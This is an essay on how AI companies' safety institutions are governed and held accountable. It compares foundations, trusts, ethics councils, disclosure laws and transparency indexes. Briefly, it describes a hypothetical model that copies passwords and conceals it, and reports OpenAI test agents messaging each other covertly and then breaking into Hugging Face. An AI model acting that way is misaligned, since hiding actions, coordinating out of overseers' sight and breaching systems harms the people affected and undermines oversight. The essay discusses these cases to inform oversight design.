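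The foundation's resources are a weaker point. The foundation's board decides if the foundation and the company disagree about what support the foundation needs. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The safety committee consists of part-time directors.

That month, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the foundation's board and the safety committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He observes the company's board but has no vote there, so the foundation now seems to have the second separate director that the attorneys general required.

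### What public benefit corporation law compels

Both companies are public benefit corporations, but that status does little by itself to protect a safety decision. Anthropic told investors that its directors must weigh stockholders' interests, its public purpose, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware law doesn't set the weight of each. Directors choosing between launching a model now and a 90-day delay that would cost $7.6 billion could lawfully do either, provided they informed themselves and weighed all three interests. The law makes it harder for shareholders to punish directors for being cautious, but it doesn't require caution.

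People whom an unsafe model might harm can't sue to enforce the balancing duty, but stockholders can. In a listed company, they need only $2 million of stock to do so, whereas outside shareholders would need roughly $108 billion of stock to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. However, the balancing duty is vaguer than the agreement. Under Delaware law, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in this balancing, so a director with billions of dollars in shares can vote on a delay.

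OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty, because they must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published how it decides what counts as one. Managers might avoid the duty by treating a dispute over a launch date as an ordinary product decision.

### Danish companies owned by foundations

Trusts and foundations that control AI companies are new, but foundations have controlled large businesses in Northern Europe for generations. Economists call these owners industrial foundations. Nobody owns the foundations themselves, and their board members typically choose their own successors. Studies have found that the companies they control perform on average no worse than others, and perhaps slightly better, although standard theory predicts that they will perform badly because no outsider can discipline their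 managers.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Steen Thomsen and colleagues used Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with others. Foundations kept their stakes longer than other owners did. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior.

However, the companies that founders give to foundations may already have been old and profitable, and would have survived longer anyway, as with careful governments and spending rules. A foundation that refuses to sell also keeps its company from disappearing in a takeover, even if it runs the business badly. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews evidence from several European countries and the United States. It is favorable to the model but warns that foundation ownership needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

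Even if foundations lengthen a company's time horizon, this helps only with some dangers. An owner that expects to still hold a company in thirty years has reason to count the company's later losses nearly in full, unlike a politician who may soon lose office. But we can't infer from a company's low debt and long life whether the foundation that owns it would give up sales to protect people outside it.

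### Novo Nordisk after its boom

Novo Nordisk, a Danish drugmaker, grew rich from obesity drugs such as Wegovy. Its controlling foundation holds about a quarter of the shares but more than 70% of the votes, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Forces Board Overhaul, Proposes Ex-CEO as Interim Chair*. By 2025, Wegovy's growth had slowed, and in August the company named a new chief executive to help revive sales.

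The company's board then proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity. The foundation wanted a much larger change, and the board gave way because the foundation controlled most of the votes, as Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported on October 21. On November 14, the chair and six other directors stepped down, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, became the new chair. According to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, Norway's oil fund abstained and the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the new directors. The two funds had too few votes to change the result.

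The foundation replaced most of the shareholder-elected board in under four weeks, which shows that its control was real. It used that control to speed up a commercial strategy for American consumers. A controlling foundation that wins a dispute with directors is therefore not necessarily the more cautious side.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation also shares in the gains, and in this respect it resembles the OpenAI Foundation more than Anthropic's trust. Owning a quarter of the shares gives it a strong reason to dismiss directors who let growth slow. Sørensen told investors that the foundation did not want to be this involved in the long term, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma’s board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. He planned to stay for two or three years.

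### Norway's ethics council

Norway's Council on Ethics is a closer test of what happens when independent advice becomes expensive to follow. The council looks for companies in the oil fund's portfolio that are involved in serious ethical violations, such as forced labor. Until November 2025, it could recommend that Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, exclude a company. The bank made the final decision, but the recommendations were public. Between 2015 and 2025, the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice, put 23 under observation and chose to engage with ten others, according to the council's own account, *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. In about 86% of these cases, the bank did exactly what the council had recommended.

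When an earlier government proposed moving the council's work into the central bank, the parliamentary finance committee unanimously favored keeping it separate, Norway's News in English reported.

That support gave way when the fund's largest holdings seemed to be at risk. In August 2025, the fund sold its Caterpillar shares on the council's advice over the use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza. The council planned to look soon at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which do work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025). On November 4, before the council had recommended excluding any of them, parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the rules, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025).

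The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, argued that an independent body could force the fund out of some of the world's largest companies, and that it would then no longer be a broad index fund. The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's stock holdings. The fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's budget. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* valued the fund's holdings in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet at $103 billion. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reported fears of a much larger sale of technology shares.

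These figures overstate the likely cost, because the fund would have put the money into other shares. If Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet returned five percentage points a year more than those other shares, the fund would have given up about $5 billion a year, or 0.3% of its value. The fund also faced political pressure, since the US government had publicly objected to the Caterpillar sale.

Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the council in protest and said the technology holdings had never been at risk, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025). If she is right, parliament restrained the council over advice that the council would not have given.

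The council still investigates companies under the interim rules, but it can only pass its findings to the bank, which can talk to the companies, vote at their meetings or sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate. The council can't publish these findings. It still publishes recommendations to readmit companies the fund has excluded, so the public sees its advice only when it favors a company.

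In October 2026, a government-appointed committee proposed making part of this change permanent. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains that the council would remain independent and continue to assess companies, but the bank would choose the response, normally trying to influence a company before excluding it. The bank would still publish exclusions and the reasons for them. The council's advice would stay secret, according to *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026), an analysis for the broadcaster NRK. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reported that the committee would also let economic considerations outweigh ethical ones.

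*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that the government will consult the public before it makes a proposal. If parliament adopts the committee's plan, the council will remain, but with less authority, and the institution responsible for the fund's returns will choose the response.

There is a reasonable case for the change. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), a unanimous parliament had agreed that the fund has two equally important ethical aims: to earn returns for present and future generations, and to avoid companies that contribute to serious violations. Elected politicians, rather than a council that judges companies one at a time, should arguably decide whether to abandon a broad index fund.

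*The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warned that the precedent would now protect a large enough company from exclusion whatever it did. The equivalent at an AI company would be a model too valuable to withhold from release.

The council lost its powers before it had given the advice that would have been expensive to follow. So an AI company's record of following its safety body's decisions is weak evidence of that body's strength if those decisions cost the company little. We could learn much more from the two delays that Kolter described if we knew how much they had cost.

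### A three-part test for a pause

Sharma, who advises international bodies on AI standards and risk, proposes that boards check whether someone has the authority to pause a release, whether the company can afford the delay, and whether anyone who bypasses the rules faces consequences. He recommends planning for a 90-day delay as a stress test, but doesn't present 90 days as the right length for every pause.

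Suppose an AI company is ten days from launching a model. In 3 of 200 test runs, the model copies passwords from the test machine and hides that it did so. The head of safety wants a 90-day delay. The head of sales has promised the model to customers, and the chief executive says a rival's model is probably no safer.

The company passes the authority part of the test if its rules already let the head of safety stop the launch after such a result, and only the board's safety committee can lift the stop. The rules should also set conditions for lifting it. For example, developers might have to find the cause and then complete 3,000 test runs without a repeat, which would show with about 95% confidence that the fault occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000. If the committee decides to launch anyway, it must first record who made the decision and why. If the chief executive can overrule the head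 of safety without the committee's approval, the model will probably launch on schedule despite the result.

The chief financial officer estimates that the delay will cost $2 billion in sales. The company can easily afford this, since it has $15 billion in cash and owes $3 billion for compute over the 90 days. But it has told investors to expect $12 billion in revenue and will now report $10 billion, and 400 product staff will lose their launch bonuses. Many of the people arguing about the delay would therefore lose money if it went ahead. Directors should have settled in advance how a safety delay affects bonuses and what they would tell investors.

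Suppose that two weeks into a delayed release, a sales manager gives ten large customers access to the model and calls it a preview. The rules need to count a preview as a release; otherwise the manager has not broken them. If they do, staff must report the breach to the committee promptly, the company must withdraw the access, and the manager must face a penalty. If the manager keeps the commission on those ten sales, colleagues will learn that a delay is easy to get around.

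Sharma's test should also cover who can change the rules, an item from the checklist. Norway's parliament changed what the council could recommend rather than overruling it on Amazon or Microsoft. A company could likewise pass all three parts of the test, then rewrite its policy just before an expensive dispute. Changes should therefore need approval from people who do not share the gains, and should not apply to a model already in testing.

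### When insulation becomes the problem

People who have no stake in a company may also know too little about it. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were sending each other messages. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then broke into Hugging Face. It isn't publicly known whether the foundation's safety committee heard of the earlier warnings. The committee can halt a release, but this model had not yet been released, so that power would have been little use unless someone had told the committee in time to change how OpenAI ran its tests.

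Board members and trustees who own no shares can still come to favor the people they oversee, out of friendship, deference or the wish to keep a prestigious position. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both of OpenAI's boards, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Anthropic's trustees need one another's votes to be reappointed each year, so a trustee who often disagrees with the others could soon lose the seat.

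Accountability is harder to fix, because the obvious remedy, letting shareholders dismiss Anthropic's trustees, would end the trustees' insulation from shareholders. Shareholders could then remove foolish trustees, but also trustees who had cost them money by delaying a model. A better compromise would let a court or attorney general remove trustees for neglect or a conflict of interest, but not for an expensive decision. Longer terms without reappointment would make dissent safer, though they would also keep bad trustees in place longer.

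Trustees and committee members can make up for some of their ignorance by hiring technical staff. Those staff should work for the oversight body and hold none of the company's stock. If the company lends its own employees instead, the body will rely on information from people whose shares may rise when a model launches.

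## Disclosing to people who can act

Trustees and safety committees can act only on problems they know about. Publishing information is one way to inform them, and it can also reach regulators, customers and staff. But publication protects a safety check only if someone who can penalize the company for ignoring the problem reads the information in time. Federal audits hurt corrupt Brazilian mayors in elections because some voters saw the findings before they voted.

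### What oil countries publish

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), founded in 2003, sets disclosure rules for oil, gas and mining. More than 50 countries have joined. Under the original rules, companies report what they paid a government, the government reports what it received, and an independent administrator compares the two. If a company reports paying $100 million and the treasury records $92 million, the government has to explain the missing $8 million.

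EITI members must now also publish production figures, licenses, the real owners of the companies and any contracts signed since January 2021. The figures can be up to two years old. The board can suspend or expel a country but can't fine it. Azerbaijan left in 2017, after the board suspended it over its restrictions on civil society groups.

Evaluations have found more disclosure but little clear effect on corruption. In *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* (2017), Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala concluded that the EITI had established itself and gotten governments to publish, but found little evidence of wider benefits for development. Sovacool and colleagues (2016) found that, on most measures, the first 16 countries to comply fully did no better than they had before complying or than other countries did. Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017), however,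 found that membership seemed to protect mineral-rich countries from rising corruption. As with spending rules, more honest governments may simply be more likely to join.

The EITI's original comparison also covers money only until it reaches the treasury, so a government can account for every dollar it received and still waste the money.

### Informing leaders or whole communities

A field experiment in Mozambique tested whether it matters who gets the information. Companies had found 180 trillion cubic feet of natural gas off Cabo Delgado, a poor northern province where few people knew much about the discovery. In March and April 2017, a campaign explained how much income the gas was expected to bring and what rights local people had to benefit from it. The sponsors included the provincial government and Mozambique's chapter of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (Armand,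 Costa and colleagues, 2019, *Using information to break the political resource curse in natural gas management*).

Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020), in *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, randomly divided 206 communities into three groups. In 50 of them, the campaign informed only the local leader, usually a village chief. In 101, it informed the leader and the residents, through public meetings, community theater and home visits. The other 55 received nothing.

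The researchers then gave each leader money to buy food for community meetings and recorded how much of it the leader spent on food. In the communities without a campaign, 47% of leaders kept some of the money, and the average share kept was 23%.

| Outcome | Only the leader informed | Whole community informed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the meeting money that the leader kept | 14 percentage points higher | No significant change |
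| Residents who knew about the gas | No significant change | 25 points higher |
| Residents' contributions to a community project | No significant change | 48% higher |
| Chance of a violent event within 5 km (13% without a campaign) | No significant change | 9 points lower |

Where only leaders learned about the gas, they took more for themselves and apparently did little to pass the information on. Where residents learned about it too, leaders did not take more. Since leaders had the information in both cases, residents' knowledge seems to have made the difference.

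However, informing everyone did not make leaders more honest than leaders in communities with no campaign. It only avoided the harm that came from informing leaders alone. Communities also did not replace more of their leaders, who face no regular elections. The reduction in violence is well supported when compared with no campaign, but it is not statistically different from the effect of informing only leaders.

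Half of the communities where residents received the information also held small meetings to discuss how to spend the future income. These meetings added no clear benefit, so telling people about the money and their rights may have been enough.

At an AI company, sending a safety report only to executives who gain from a launch would be like informing only the leader. They might use it to prepare to defend the launch or to reassign the people who wrote it. Sending the same report to the safety committee and the wider safety staff would make it harder to ignore. These are inferences about executives from evidence on village chiefs, and the campaign told people about future income, not about a leader's misconduct.

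The campaign also took far more effort than putting a document online. In the communities that received the full campaign, 91% of the sampled households sent someone to a meeting. A 200-page report on a new AI model is public, but few of the people the model affects will read the report or know what they could do about it.

Armand and colleagues point out that standards like the EITI's depend on governments' goodwill, and that corrupt governments with resource income have less reason to take them seriously. Voluntary disclosure by AI companies has the same weakness.

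### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose about their main model and how they build, release and monitor it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities award one point for each of 100 items. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The averages aren't comparable, because the method changed each time.

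| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Items | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 | 36 | 40 | 48 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports, which could include new information | Same 100 | 51 | 47 | 49 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies wrote reports; researchers compiled the other six | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | 46 | 41 | 35 |

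Part of the improvement in 2024 came from the researchers asking companies for information. Companies published information on an average of 16.6 items that they had not made public before. In 2025 the researchers made several items stricter. For example, they no longer gave a point for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". A company could therefore lose points without disclosing less than before.

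There is better evidence that companies became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies CRFM contacted in 2024 agreed to write reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic wrote one in 2024 but not in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much compute and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

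None of this shows that money made companies secretive. IBM, a large and long-established company, scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history. The three most open companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do, but Amazon has the same focus and scored only 39.

To judge a safety institution, it is most useful to know how the company divides compute among its teams. DeepSeek, IBM and Writer disclosed this, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not. Outsiders therefore couldn't have used the published figures to check a promise like OpenAI's 20% pledge.

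### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and support their safety teams. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence on each up to the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, then Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored 13%.

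A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Some may have had good security without disclosing it. But at least one company satisfied each of the three items on weight security, so others could probably have disclosed more without helping anyone steal the weights.

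Some high scores also mean little. Companies that don't make audio or images received full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images.

Only Google and the start-up Inflection received the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the item that comes closest to measuring the strength of a safety institution. To earn it, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI did not get this point despite its top overall score, so a company can score high even when the public can't tell whether its safety team has any power.

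Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they have been met, and that companies publish a report on each one, perhaps six months after signing. Asking companies for information seems to help. When companies were later asked about protecting model weights for the transparency index, eight of 13 disclosed enough to earn the point, some for the first time.

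### What the law now requires

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in revenue, according to MultiState (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

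The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the compulsory AI Act. Wan and colleagues found that by late 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the whole code, xAI had signed only part of it, and Meta had refused to sign.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
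| What the company must publish | Its safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Its safety framework | A summary of its training data; summaries of its framework and model reports where these help to reduce serious risks |
| What it must tell officials | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risks from its own use of its models | Critical safety incidents | Its full framework, a report on each model that poses serious risks, and serious incidents |
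| How fast it must report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| Can it weaken its own framework? | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if it records its reasons and sends officials the new version, but it must still reduce serious risks |

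California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026. It did not prevent the change because it requires companies to follow a framework but lets them choose most of the commitments in it. A company can also change its framework first and explain afterwards. It could remove a required test on March 1, launch a model on March 5 and publish its reasons on March 31, too late for a reader who disagreed to influence the launch.

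The European rules are stronger here because a company that weakens its framework still has a separate legal duty to assess and reduce serious risks, so officials can object to the new framework itself, not just to a failure to follow it.

Much of what companies report under these laws is also confidential. In California, critical incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank and may keep useful details from attackers, but the public then depends on that office to notice a pattern and respond.

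Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law left them out.

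An auditor can check facts that a company would otherwise report about itself, such as whether it finished the tests it promised. The audit's value depends on the standard the auditor uses. California's draft would have used the company's own safety rules, so a company that promised 30 days of testing and did 25 would have failed, while one that promised five days and did five would have passed.

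### The fines compared with revenue

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate of $17.0 billion. That is far too small to influence a decision about a valuable model. New York's $3 million fine for a later violation equals about 23 minutes of revenue. A company can commit several violations, but it would take 7,600 fines of $1 million to match the estimated cost of a 90-day delay.

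The European maximum fine is much larger, but it is based on the previous year's revenue, so during a boom it is small relative to current revenue. In 2026, the maximum for Anthropic is 3% of the nearly $4.6 billion it earned in 2025, or about $138 million. That is roughly 18 hours of revenue at the third-quarter rate. In 2027, the maximum will rise to about $1.5 billion if revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third. This would be about a fifth of the cost of the delay, and a regulator would also have to discover the violation and choose to impose the maximum.

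Besides leading to a fine, a public finding of a violation could worry customers, lower the share price or prompt lawsuits. For a company as rich as Anthropic, these other consequences probably do more than the fines to make disclosure effective, but they depend on the public learning what happened.

### Employees who report a danger

Employees often know about a problem before any regulator does. In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a passage that a California Assembly analysis quotes, they wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this.

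SB 53 addresses part of this concern. It forbids developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. According to CalMatters, the protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors at least every quarter. Directors can then learn of a danger even if the employee's manager wants to keep it quiet.

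These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. They also don't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. One of the OpenAI researchers dismissed in October 2026 had been in contact with METR, and this part of SB 53 would not protect an employee for such contact. The loss of a safety team's compute might not count as a specific and substantial danger either, although it could be an early sign that a company's safety institutions are weakening.

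The law can protect an employee's job, but someone with valuable stock still has a financial reason to stay silent.

### Filings for investors

Since it went public in November 2026, Anthropic has had to file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It must also announce some events within four business days, including changes to its charter and cyberattacks that matter to investors. If Anthropic amended its charter to change the trust's powers, the public would therefore learn of it quickly. No similar rule requires Anthropic to disclose that it shortened a safety test or that management ignored a safety committee, unless these would matter to investors.

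Investors have more power than most readers of a safety report because they can sell their shares and sue over misleading statements. Even a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost shareholders far more than any fine under the AI laws. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Since Anthropic's listing, that protection has covered a researcher there who believes the company has misled investors about its tests and reports it.

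Investors mainly need to know what could lower the value of their shares. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that the prospectus accounts for what AI could cost shareholders but not for the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. The risk section, which makes up about 30% of the filing, treats catastrophes and job losses as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills.

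Chakravorti proposes a second document, a Public Risk Statement. Among other things, it would explain who checks AI systems and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule them. Chakravorti has a stake in the proposal, because such a statement could draw on a register of AI harms that Chakravorti runs. But the criticism is fair, because a prospectus that fully met investors' needs could still leave out a danger that the company would never have to pay for.

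As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report on how it has served the public, but Delaware law requires this report only every two years and only to stockholders. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts rather than their results. A public, yearly report that includes results would be a modest improvement and would need no new law.

### Figures to publish each quarter

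Existing disclosures contain a lot about models and policies but little about whether a safety institution still has any influence. The transparency index, for example, records whether a company has a body that reviews models before release, but not how often that body has delayed one. A few figures published regularly would help, though no company has tested them and managers could make each one look better than the reality.

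| Figure | What a change could reveal | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days from the final version of each model to its launch | Less time for testing as sales grow | Better tools can shorten tests harmlessly; long tests of minor models can hide a short test of a major one |
| Tests planned and tests completed for each release | Checks that staff dropped or ran out of time to finish | Managers can plan fewer tests |
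| Safety share of compute, with research and monitoring separate | Products taking capacity from safety work | Managers can relabel product work as safety work |
| Requests for a delay, and how many managers granted or overrode | Safety staff losing influence | Staff may stop asking if they expect a refusal |
| Changes to safety rules, with the old text, the reason and who approved them | A loosening of the rules during a boom | Many small edits can hide an important one; managers can ignore a rule without changing it |

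Averages would be especially misleading for testing time. If a company tests four minor updates for 60 days each and a powerful new model for five days, the average is 49 days. The company should therefore publish the testing time for each release and identify the most capable model.

A company that reports how many safety requests managers overrode should also report how many requests staff made. Suppose safety staff ask for ten delays in one quarter and managers override two. The next quarter, staff ask for none, so managers override none. If the company publishes only overrides, the second quarter looks better, but staff may have given up asking. The models may also have been safer, and a director could find out by talking to the staff in private.

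Publication also carries risks. Exact testing dates could reveal launch plans to rivals, and details of a failed test could help attackers. The company could publish figures for each model after launch, without technical details, and give the full information to its safety committee and outside assessors.

Quarterly figures come too late to stop a particular launch, so the committee needs the same information about a model before deciding whether to release it. The safety staff who did the work should also see the figures, since they are most likely to notice a false one and now have a protected way to report some of what they find.
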